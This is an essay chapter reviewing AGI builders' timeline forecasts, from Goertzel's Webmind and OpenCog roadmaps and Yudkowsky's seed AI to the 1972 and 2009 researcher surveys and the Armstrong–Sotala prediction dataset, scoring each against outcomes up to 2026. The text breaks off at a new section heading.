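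In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), Ben Goertzel, who headed one of these companies, repeated Peter Voss's rough explanation of why there were so few. Voss, who soon afterwards founded another, estimated that 80% of people in AI did not want to work on general intelligence. By his estimate, journals and grant bodies pushed 80% of the others into different work, and 80% of those who remained started from wrong ideas. That leaves 0.8% of the field, and Voss thought nearly all of these people lacked the money to build what they had in mind. The percentages were guesses, but they help explain the builders' confidence, because people who believe that almost nobody has made a serious attempt will not learn much from forty years of other people's failures.

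### Webmind

Goertzel trained as a mathematician and taught mathematics, computing and psychology before he became an entrepreneur. In an essay from about 1996, *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he predicted that the World Wide Web would become an intelligent system. He expected this to begin "certainly within a matter of years" and the system to mature over a couple of decades.

He argued that the best computers of the time were much less powerful than a chicken's brain, but that all the computers on the internet together could in principle support human-level intelligence. He thought building one giant machine instead was a mistake, because it would become outdated during construction. If engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and finished in 1999, chip speeds would have doubled twice, and the machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips.

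Goertzel promised to put a prototype called WebMind on his website in mid-1997. He probably missed that date, since by his later account he started programming this version only in April and handed most of the work to a colleague in September. That year he and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, founded Intelligenesis, later Webmind Inc., to build and sell WebMind.

Goertzel pictured the mind as many small programs, or agents, that find patterns in one another and create new agents. Suppose the system is reading financial news. Agents that work a little like a neural network detect that "drought" and "wheat" often appear together. Reasoning agents use this clue to infer that droughts raise the price of wheat. An evolutionary procedure combines existing concepts into new ones, such as price rises caused by weather, and the reasoning agents check whether the new concepts are useful. The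 project was a hybrid, with many more kinds of components than Cyc.

Intelligenesis hoped to pay for its research by predicting markets. The trade journalist Rogers reported, apparently in late 1998, that the company expected Webmind to be ready for commercial use by the end of January. The company claimed that adding Webmind's reading of the news to trading models increased their profits by 300% to more than 1,100%, and raised the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. Potential customers were not convinced, and Goertzel found the product almost impossible to sell. The company was also short of cash, and more than once money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out.

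Goertzel wrote the unusually frank essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) a week after the company closed. In it, he said he had twice believed the research was almost finished. In 1999 the separate modules for reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and, he wrote, "Real intelligence was just around the corner!" Then the code became too complex to manage, and a team in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 the engineers had written nearly all of the new version, and he thought they were ready to start teaching it.

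They finished version 0.5 early in 2001 and found what he called "two small problems". It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of parameters that all affected one another and controlled such things as how speculative its reasoning was. Even a hundred parameters with two settings each would allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Unlike a neural network, Webmind had no training algorithm to set them all automatically, so the engineers had to find good values mostly by trial and error, and every experiment was slow.

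At its peak Webmind Inc. employed 130 people, about 60 of them in Brazil. Around 50 scientists and engineers worked on its main system, the AI Engine. In 2001 an overseas media company withdrew from a multimillion-dollar investment at the last minute, and Webmind closed on 2 April.

Goertzel described the engine as "¾ finished" and compared it to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone. But nobody had yet been able to teach it much, so the fraction can only refer to the design and the code, and is very little evidence of how much of the intended intelligence the engine had. Webmind Inc. said in the notice announcing its likely bankruptcy that the engine would have "true human-level intelligence" when complete, and that completion had been scheduled for mid-2002.

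That same month, Goertzel gave a new timetable, assuming he found funding. A first version that could hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience would take 18 to 24 months. It would be much stupider than people overall, but a version that matched them might follow within a couple of years of its release, by about 2005. A dramatically smarter one would probably follow a few years later.

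### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel and several colleagues, many of them in Brazil, started again with a system called Novamente. Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that it had been mostly a spare-time project since 2001 and that three people now worked on it full-time. He estimated that the programming was "maybe 40 percent complete", compared with three quarters for the previous system six years earlier.

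The team was trying to raise Novamente like a baby. It controlled a figure in a simulated 3D world, where a human teacher played fetch with it or hid an object to test whether it remembered that the object still existed. Customers such as the National Institutes of Health paid for parts of the software, but they wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns in data, and none wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself.

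In the 2007 talk, Goertzel said powerful AGI "could quite possibly" arrive by 2020 through computer science if there was a concerted effort to fund the area, though he joked that 2020 had a nice ring to it. He thought his own project could get there in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He expected the other main route, copying the workings of the brain, to take until about 2040.

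Goertzel had also given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Three years later, a reporter for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009) heard him speak and wrote that he now gave it seven years, which kept the date at 2016. Goertzel told the audience that the work needed money and C++ programmers. The reporter was unimpressed, partly because Goertzel spent a long time on the ambiguity of ordinary language, which AI researchers had been struggling with from the start.

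In 2008 Novamente and a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, released a cleaned-up part of the code as OpenCog, which anyone could read and change. Its roadmap of 2011 is the most detailed long-range schedule in this group. OpenCog planned these stages:

- 2011 to 2012: a game character with "toddler-level" intelligence that answers questions in simple English.
- 2013 to 2014: a complete, integrated early version of an AGI mind, which can also control robots in a laboratory.
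- 2015 to 2016: robots that work outside the laboratory, and software that combines published research with experimental data.
- 2017 to 2018: an artificial scientist that runs a small molecular biology laboratory on its own, a household robot and a virtual assistant.
- 2019 to 2021: "Full-On Human Level AGI".
- 2021 to 2023: advanced self-improvement.

OpenCog's developers produced research software and many papers, but no artificial scientist or human-level mind. In a later conference paper, *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu admitted that systems of this type remained "partially implemented and inadequately tested", then set out another roadmap.

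The current successor, OpenCog Hyperon, is built around a shared network of knowledge that programs can search and rewrite, including the parts that describe the programs themselves. An early test version came out in 2024. At a conference in Panama that year, Goertzel said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032.

These dates slipped faster before 2011 than after it. In 2001 Goertzel hoped for a human-level system by about 2005, and by 2011 OpenCog was aiming for about 2020, so the date moved back fifteen years in ten. From 2011 to 2024 it moved back another nine or ten years in thirteen, using the middle of his latest range. By his own estimates, then, the goal has been getting closer since 2011. But by 2024 he was forecasting a field that had made enormous progress without OpenCog, so the later date is weaker evidence about his own project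 than the earlier ones were.

### The seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with two donors in 2000 to build what he called a "seed AI". The plan was for programmers to write a fairly limited system that understood its own design well enough to improve it. Each improved version would be better at making further improvements, until the system far surpassed people. If this worked, a small team would have to build only the first version.

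Yudkowsky had been thinking about such feedback since 1996. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, quotes a passage in which he assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once machines as capable as people take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three:

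2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Under the formula, speed becomes infinite after four years. The later doublings would take much longer than the formula implies, because a faster designer still has to wait for factories to make the chips and for experiments to finish.

The website gives the prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it wrong. That is not quite fair, because the quoted passage contains no calendar date. It counts time from the point when machines equal people, so its argument is untested until that happens.

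Yudkowsky did give dates for his own project. Around 2001 he expected a small team of programmers to develop an AI capable of surpassing humanity between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute published long design documents but never produced a working seed AI. Within a few years he came to think that building one without knowing how to control it would be disastrous, and the institute began researching that problem instead.

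He later told readers to treat his writings up to about 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a much clearer retraction than anything from Simon. It had more to do with safety than with dates, and it doesn't make the forecast any better, but it would now be misleading to quote the 2001 timetable as his considered view.

### Adaptive AI and CAM-Brain

Voss founded Adaptive AI in the early 2000s and has since led a series of companies with the same goal. His "neuro-symbolic" design is another hybrid, combining perception, language, action and symbolic reasoning in one system. Voss says in *The Secret is Out* that a dedicated AGI prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, "long before LLMs" (large language models). This exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI released GPT-2, an LLM, in February 2019.

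Shortly afterwards Voss's company turned to call centres. Callers needed reliable answers quickly, so the engineers added many hand-written rules about language and business, and Voss concedes that they knowingly stepped into a "Narrow AI Trap". More recently he launched a project for adult-level general intelligence, which began by removing those rules. Novamente had faced a similar problem, because making software useful to its paying customers took the builders away from general intelligence.

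Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain project shows that the overconfidence wasn't limited to people who wrote rules. At the Japanese laboratory ATR, and later at Starlab in Brussels, de Garis used reprogrammable chips to evolve small neural networks, which he planned to assemble into an artificial brain. In the title of a paper, he forecast a billion-neuron brain by 2001. Starlab went bankrupt that year, and the brain was never built. Goertzel admired the hardware but pointed out that nobody on the project had a clear idea of how to get intelligence out of it.

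### Forecasts that depend on money

Minimum ratios run to December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, about 1996: WebMind prototype on his website | Mid-1997 | None | Probably not met |
| Intelligenesis, about 1998: Webmind ready for commercial use | End of January, apparently 1999 | None | Not met; the company sold simpler products later |
| Webmind Inc., by 2001: engine with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 | None stated | Not met |
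| Goertzel, 2001: first version that converses and learns | October 2002 to April 2003 | Funding | Cannot be scored |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001: seed AI surpasses humanity | 2008 or 2010 | None | Not met, at least 2.8; he abandoned the plan |
| Goertzel, 2006: the Singularity | 2016 | "If we really, really try" | Cannot be scored |
| Goertzel, 2007: AGI through Novamente | 2012 | Enough funding, and everything goes right | Cannot be scored |
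| Goertzel, 2007: AGI by anyone | 2020 | Concerted funding of the field | Not met, at least 1.5, if spending on deep learning counts |
| OpenCog, 2011: artificial scientist | 2018 | The design is roughly right | Not met by OpenCog, at least 2 |
| OpenCog, 2011: human-level AGI | 2021 | The design is roughly right | Not met, at least 1.5 |

A builder who never gets funded can say "five years, if funded" indefinitely, and listeners may remember the five years but forget the condition. Suppose a builder privately thinks a project has a 10% chance of getting funded and, if funded, a 50% chance of producing AGI within five years. Those estimates imply only a 5% chance that the project will produce AGI in the next five years, or slightly more if it could succeed without funding.

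Goertzel's condition in 2007 was even harder to test, because he also required everything to go right, and any serious delay is evidence that something went wrong. Taken literally, his forecast gives five years only as the shortest time he could imagine, not as an estimate of when the work would finish. It may still have been worth telling investors.

OpenCog's 2011 schedule deserves more credit, so it should also be scored for accuracy. The team had planned around its shortage of staff and wrote that more money might bring some tasks forward, so a lack of new funding is a weak excuse for missing the dates. The team also warned that the timeline might be much longer if the ideas behind the design were "profoundly incorrect or incomplete". That warning can't excuse a miss at all, because the builders were asking people to believe that the design was sound.

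Webmind is the best evidence of what money could do, because it had some for about three years. Its budget was never secure. In a later essay, Goertzel wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, and he thought the company would have survived if the last investor had not pulled out. But he also wrote that "there wasn't really any way to speed up the progress" of the thinking machine. The team had lost time in dead ends that it could recognise only by trying them. If he was right, more money in 1998 would have kept the company alive longer but might not have brought the machine much closer by 2001.

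### Could anyone check?

Outsiders had little evidence for judging Webmind's progress. The company's code was private. Goertzel had no intelligence test for Webmind and thought nobody could design one until many programs of the same type existed. The company's investors mostly didn't try to judge the technology. One venture capitalist raised money by telling people they could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle" if the company failed.

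OpenCog's developers were more open. They published their code and set short-term goals that somebody could have checked. OpenCog's *RoadmapDetail* linked to a month-by-month work schedule for 2009 to 2011. The project's *Roadmap* set an internal deadline of 15 July 2011 for version 0.4, in which a character in a simple game world would learn from a human player. The team planned to show it at a conference at Google's headquarters.

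A game character can learn about toy blocks without being a measurable fraction of the way to a human mind. The same problem had applied to the speed milestones that DARPA's vehicle met. AGI researchers knew about this problem, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a joint paper from 2012, proposed seven scenarios as milestones that different projects could share. Shared tests would have let outsiders compare the systems with one another and with ordinary AI programs. They would not have made the predicted dates reliable, because nobody knew how much work lay between milestones.

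### Was it the money?

The builders' best defence is that they had almost no funding compared with today's AI laboratories, which spend billions of dollars a year. A small, part-time effort is not a fair test of an ambitious design. On this view, the record shows that investors were unwilling to pay for AGI, but not whether the designs would have worked.

If all 50 people on Webmind's AI Engine had worked for the company's full three and a half years, they would have put in 175 person-years. Cyc used about 2,000, more than eleven times as many, and still did not start learning by itself. In 2001, Goertzel complained that Cyc's team had been working for an awfully long time without much to show for it, and wondered how they had stayed funded.

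Cyc's failure is good evidence against the idea that a symbolic project in trouble mainly needs another decade of ordinary funding, but we can't infer from it what OpenCog would have done with $10 billion. Cyc's design was very different, and Goertzel thought that typing in knowledge was the wrong approach. Cyc's $200 million was also spread over forty years, or about $5 million a year, which is tiny by the standards of a modern laboratory.

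But the builders hadn't asked for $10 billion. In April 2001 Goertzel forecast 18 to 24 months of work. With the 50 people he had at the peak, that is 75 to 100 person-years. At Cyc's rate of about $100,000 per person-year, the first version would have cost $7.5 million to $10 million. If AGI actually costs thousands of times as much, the lack of money doesn't excuse the forecast, because it badly underestimated the cost.

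Goertzel did eventually raise more than that, in December 2017, when SingularityNET, an organisation he had co-founded, sold about $36 million of a cryptocurrency token. Only part of the money could go to OpenCog, because SingularityNET was also building a marketplace for AI services, so this wasn't a clean test of the old condition either. Still, OpenCog had not produced human-level AGI by 2021.

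### Wrong about the project, less wrong about the field

None of these groups built AGI, and the strongest systems of 2026 use different methods. Their forecasts of their own progress were about as bad as Lenat's, but their forecasts for the field have held up better. Saying in 2007 that AGI could come by 2020 was eccentric, and the date was still too early. But if AGI arrives in 2030, Goertzel's forecast for the field will have been off by ten years, while a forecast of 2060 will have been off by thirty.

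The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the more careful critics. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts did. He admitted that emotion and experience influenced his view as much as Kurzweil's. By October 2026 he was describing AI proofs of some of the most important conjectures in his field. His 2008 claim isn't false, since he gave no firm date and AGI has not arrived, but the enthusiasts' sense of how soon machines might do such work now looks more accurate than his.

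The enthusiasts deserve only limited credit for this, because a prediction of "within ten years" will eventually come true if it is repeated often enough. Goertzel's reasons are better evidence of foresight than his dates, and they were only partly right. He was right in 1996 that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and that some methods might work badly on a small scale and very well on a large one. He also seems to have been right in 2007 that computer scientists would not have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain. But he had advised against giant purpose-built machines, which the leading laboratories now use.

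He was also wrong about which methods would benefit from the extra computing power. In 2001 he thought a small Israeli company that was using statistical learning to understand and produce language neglected "deep cognition". Webmind's engineers had tried to get their system to learn language just by extracting patterns from texts. That didn't work very well on the computers they had, so they turned to databases of grammar rules that linguists had written by hand.

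## Surveys and collections of forecasts

Most of the forecasts described so far are on record because they were bold or because the project behind them failed conspicuously. Surveys also include people who would never have announced a date in public, so they give a fairer picture of what builders as a group expected. Few were conducted before deep learning. The two most useful are a 1972 survey of computer scientists and a 2009 survey of AGI researchers.

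### Computer scientists in 1972

Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, wrote the first known survey about human-level AI. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) traces it to a June 1972 conference at a villa on Lake Como, where ten men, nearly all of them computer scientists, discussed what intelligent machines might do to society. Michie gave them the questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He then sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence.

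The main question was how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers as:

- 20 years or less: 27%
- 20 to 50 years: 32%
- more than 50 years: 42%

The survey respondents were much more cautious than the famous founders. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1972, barely a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines within the next two decades.

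Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year deadline passed in 2022, so as of December 2026, nearly 60% of the respondents' predictions were too early and just over 40% have been right so far.

Many of the forecasts that were too early may not have been far off. Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, puts the median answer at fifty years. If AGI arrives in 2030, that answer will have a slippage ratio of about 1.2, compared with 3.5 for Simon's 1960 forecast. The median is rough, though, because respondents seem to have had only five options. Someone who expected AGI in 35 years, which would give a ratio of 1.7, may have ticked "50".

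The survey came too late to show what the typical researcher thought in the 1950s. By 1972 the field had had several failures, and Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". The same 67 people might have been far more hopeful in 1960. Grace concludes that researchers were very optimistic at first but soon lost that optimism, which contradicts the old joke that AI researchers have predicted "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth.

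Michie warned that his survey recorded only opinions and that nobody yet had an objective way to predict the field's progress. He was more hopeful about the next step. He listed seven abilities that even a primitive general intelligence would need, such as making plans, recovering when a plan fails and learning from past mistakes. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon had only one of the seven, because its programmers had written a routine for every likely situation. Michie thought walking to the tobacconist and back was a much harder mission, since the front door might be locked or the stairs blocked.

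Each of the seven abilities already existed in some experimental program, and Michie wrote that complete working models "now seem not very far off". But he thought the most important ability, learning general rules from particular cases, was also the least understood. He did not estimate how long it would take to get from a working model to near-human performance. Nobody can score this forecast. It was probably more typical of working researchers than Simon's.

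### AGI researchers in 2009

Nobody seems to have repeated Michie's exercise for more than thirty years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the survey closest to the builders of hybrid systems, which questioned 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel of Webmind and OpenCog was one of the three people who conducted it. Eleven participants were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

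Participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. For each, they gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would have happened.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the median estimates for a machine passing the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, though individual answers varied widely. Two 2010 blog posts, both titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, discuss the results. The first reports that 15 of the 21 participants expected a machine to pass by the 2040s, but that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, particularly the one about superhuman intelligence. The second calls it odd that 42% expected a machine to pass the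 Turing test in ten to twenty years while only 38% expected one with a third-grader's abilities in that time, although the difference is only one participant.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends heavily on how long they talk. When some participants asked about this, the organisers told them to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to get through five minutes. This was a sensible precaution. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges, and many news reports said it had passed, but leading AI researchers were not convinced, according to Nautilus.

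Machines have since passed the short version of the test much more convincingly. In a controlled five-minute test in 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people, when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. An hour with a suspicious expert is a harder test, and there is no agreement on whether or when a machine first passed it. But Goertzel and colleagues described the milestone to their readers simply as conversing "well enough to pass as a human". By that standard, the median best guess was about fifteen years too late.

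The group's probabilities were better than its best guesses. If its confidence rose evenly from 10% in 2020 to 50% in 2040, it gave about a one-in-five chance that a machine would pass by 2025, so a pass by then would not be a great surprise.

The other milestones are harder to score. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post by destinyland on the technology site Slashdot, gives the numbers for the last two.

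| Milestone | Answers in 2009 | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Median best guess 2040 | Passed in five-minute tests by 2025 | Best guess about 15 years too late, unless only an hour-long test counts |
| Third-grade problem-solving | 38% said 10 to 20 years | Chatbots easily solve third-grade written problems | The 38% were about right |
| Nobel-quality science | 7 of 21 said within 20 years | AI has proved major open conjectures, which is at least comparable | The 7 were arguably right, and most of the others too late |
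| Superhuman intelligence | 5 of 21 said within 20 years | Only in some fields | Open until 2029 |

Some of the participants' comments have proved more accurate than their dates. One thought that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Another expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide the ways it is better than people. GPT-4.5 had to be given a character to play in a Turing test, which fits this argument quite well.

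The group did worse on how AGI would come about. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year in new funding (or $1 billion, on the copies with a typo), participants changed their predictions by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the work by attracting people who cared more about grants than research. Some pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere because the participants had the most to gain from more money. The answers are also hard to reconcile with the usual complaint of the small AGI companies that only a lack of funds was holding them back.

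The participants now seem to have underestimated the importance of money. The strongest systems of 2026 come from laboratories that spend billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing. A strong majority also expected AGI to come from an "integrative" design that combined several methods, and only a few strongly favoured any single technique, including neural networks. Nearly all of a modern chatbot's ability comes from one large neural network, although a chatbot with a search engine and a calculator could be called integrative. As a group, the participants were mostly wrong about the method and too pessimistic about at least one date.

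### Were AGI researchers unusual?

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. That is hard to accept for one of them, taken at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary. A handpicked group of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, answered a question about when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the group, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never, which leaves 18% for anything sooner. The question was stricter than a Turing test, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on.

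The futurist Bruce Klein ran the other poll online in 2007. Most of its 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 50 years. This resembles the AGI researchers' view, but the respondents were self-selected, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

A better comparison comes from 2012 and 2013, when the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups the same question, about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median date for a 50% chance of such machines is 2040 for people from AGI conferences, 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. Only 10% of the Greek group replied, compared with 65% of the AGI group. The AGI group was again the most optimistic,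 but by eight to ten years rather than many decades.

Mainstream researchers' forecasts have since moved closer to those of the AGI researchers. In large surveys of people who had published at machine learning conferences, AI Impacts found a median forecast of 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. The AGI researchers' answer of 2040 no longer looks like the enthusiasm of a fringe group, though the shift doesn't prove them right, since none of these dates has arrived.

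### The spreadsheet error

Surveys cover only a few years, so researchers have also collected predictions from books, articles and interviews. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature from 1950 onward. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level machines.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI*. To compare them, Armstrong turned each into a single year. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he took the year the forecaster considered 50% likely, if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. This works well enough for "2020 to 2030", but it would turn John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977 into 2229, a year McCarthy never suggested.

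Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years or more and did no better than non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Many later writers could reasonably conclude from this that AI researchers' forecasts were no more reliable than journalists'.

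Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake, which Grace (2016) describes in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. She noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had reached a prediction. The label applied to AI researchers who relied on intuition and to journalists who relied on what researchers had said, but not to researchers who gave an argument. It was attached to 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

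As a result, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who probably misquoted Minsky, counted as an expert.

Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously misclassified, so the original finding might have held after correct sorting. It would still have been weak evidence about accuracy, because the graphs showed how far ahead people predicted, and two groups can predict equally far ahead without being equally accurate. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged this about the experts. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence of inaccuracy. A forecast of "twenty years" looks the same on such a graph whether it was made in 1965 or 2010, even though the first failed in 1985 and the second runs until 2030.

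There does seem to be sound evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection, also shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI would be.

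### What the corrected collection shows

AI Impacts reduced the original collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results that the compilers had entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Grace had already noticed that the original listed Michie's survey twice, under two names. This survey was the best evidence from the early 1970s, with 63 usable answers by her count, but it counted as only two predictions. The collection had eleven other predictions from before 1980.

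AI Impacts also sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong replaced his old comparison with one based on these groups. The table's counts of people and median years cover predictions made since 2000. Armstrong's percentages, in the last two columns, seem to include older ones.

| Group | People | Median year for human-level AI | Predicted it in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
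|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The groups are small, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier in the period. But the surveys of 2006 and 2012 point in the same direction, so the difference is probably real.

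The medians are also less precise than they look. AI Impacts recorded the year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. If a researcher who expected human-level AI in 2030 said yes when asked whether it would arrive by 2060, the entry would be 2060. This method can only make people look more cautious than they were.

When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the public predictions were about a decade earlier on average. The difference was smaller for AGI researchers. The median of their public predictions was 2033, which was seven years earlier than their median in the 2009 survey but two years later than their median in a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Working on AGI therefore seems to have affected people's forecasts more than speaking in public did.

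The six oldest predictions in the collection also show the early optimism, since all of them put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. After those six, the predicted time to AI changed surprisingly little, and was about the same in predictions made before and after 2000.

The collection is still not a fair sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from the interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He puts the remainder at 29, but that would bring the total to 75, so the correct figure is probably 19.

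Kruel's interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI also commissioned the search. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, would have found quite different predictions. The collection is good evidence of what MIRI's acquaintances thought, but much weaker evidence about builders in general.

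### Builders who gave no dates

A collection of dated forecasts also leaves out anyone who never gave a date, including some of the longest-running projects. Soar, which Allen Newell worked on for the last decade of his life, has been in development since the early 1980s. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, has an even longer history. Both groups wanted one design that could account for human thinking as a whole, a goal about as ambitious as anything Lenat attempted. But they usually tested their work on small tasks with measurable results. An ACT-R model of mental arithmetic, for instance, should take about as long as a person does and make similar mistakes.

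Pei Wang's NARS, a reasoning system for a machine that never has enough knowledge or time, is closer to OpenCog in its aims. If it has seen ten ravens and nine were black, it stores the proportion, 90%, and a measure of how little evidence ten ravens provide. Like Soar and ACT-R, NARS has not produced a general intelligence. None of the three projects is known for promising one by a particular year, although Newell had co-authored the chess forecast in the 1950s.

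These projects shouldn't count as successes just because they have no missed deadlines on record. Their builders may have privately hoped for as much as Lenat did. Still, judging symbolic AI by its broken promises leaves out the projects that made none.

By 1974 McCarthy had stopped forecasting. He held that nobody could estimate how far off human-level programs were, because they would almost certainly require new concepts first. Three years later he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and gave a range of five to 500 years. The range is nearly useless for planning, but its geometric mean is 50 years, which points to 2027 and equals Grace's median for the 1972 survey. McCarthy gave no sign that he intended 50 years as an estimate.

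Researchers who refuse to give a date may still expect a lot from AI. At Lake Como in 1972, McCarthy considered it "too early to speculate" about the social effects of AI. Powell found that the speech he had planned for the same meeting was full of confidence, and promised that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. She argues that the group's caution was partly disingenuous, and that Michie was cautious partly because a government-backed review threatened his funding. Her evidence is strongest for Michie, whose plans for the meeting grew to include the benefits of AI as that threat came closer.

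### The panel of 1984

By the early 1980s, some of the sharpest warnings about hype came from AI builders. Companies were buying expert systems, and investors were excited. In 1984 several senior researchers held a panel on what might go wrong, which is where the phrase "AI winter" comes from. Drew McDermott, who chaired it, described "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and that this would end in disaster. He proposed that researchers discipline themselves and educate the public.

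Muehlhauser quotes other insiders who said similar things at the time. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the new fad would lead to the same disappointment. In 1984 Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Minsky had expected in 1967 that AI would be largely solved within a generation, but about halfway through that period he was saying that real advances would need future breakthroughs.

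The warning was correct. Most expert-system companies disappeared within a few years, and funding shrank. The warning is hard to score because it had no date and was partly a plea to prevent what it described. Still, it was one of the better forecasts in the record, and it came from people who built symbolic systems.

### A fairer verdict on builders

Builders as a group look considerably more accurate in the surveys than in the famous quotations. In 1972 most computer scientists in or near the field did not share Simon's timetable. In 2009 the typical AGI researcher predicted too late a date for AI to pass the Turing test.

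They don't look like good forecasters, however. Most of the 1972 answers were still too early. The 2009 group disagreed so much that some members were bound to be roughly right, but an outsider at the time could not have known which of them to believe. In *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal version of the 2009 survey, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) stressed that the experts strongly disagreed about both the timing and the order of the milestones.

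The surveys also leave a large gap in the evidence because they asked respondents to forecast only the field's progress, not their own systems' progress. In 2009 Goertzel helped collect forecasts that put a machine capable of passing the Turing test at about 2040, but two years later the roadmap for his own project, OpenCog, forecast full human-level AGI by 2021.

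## Why builders misjudge their own projects

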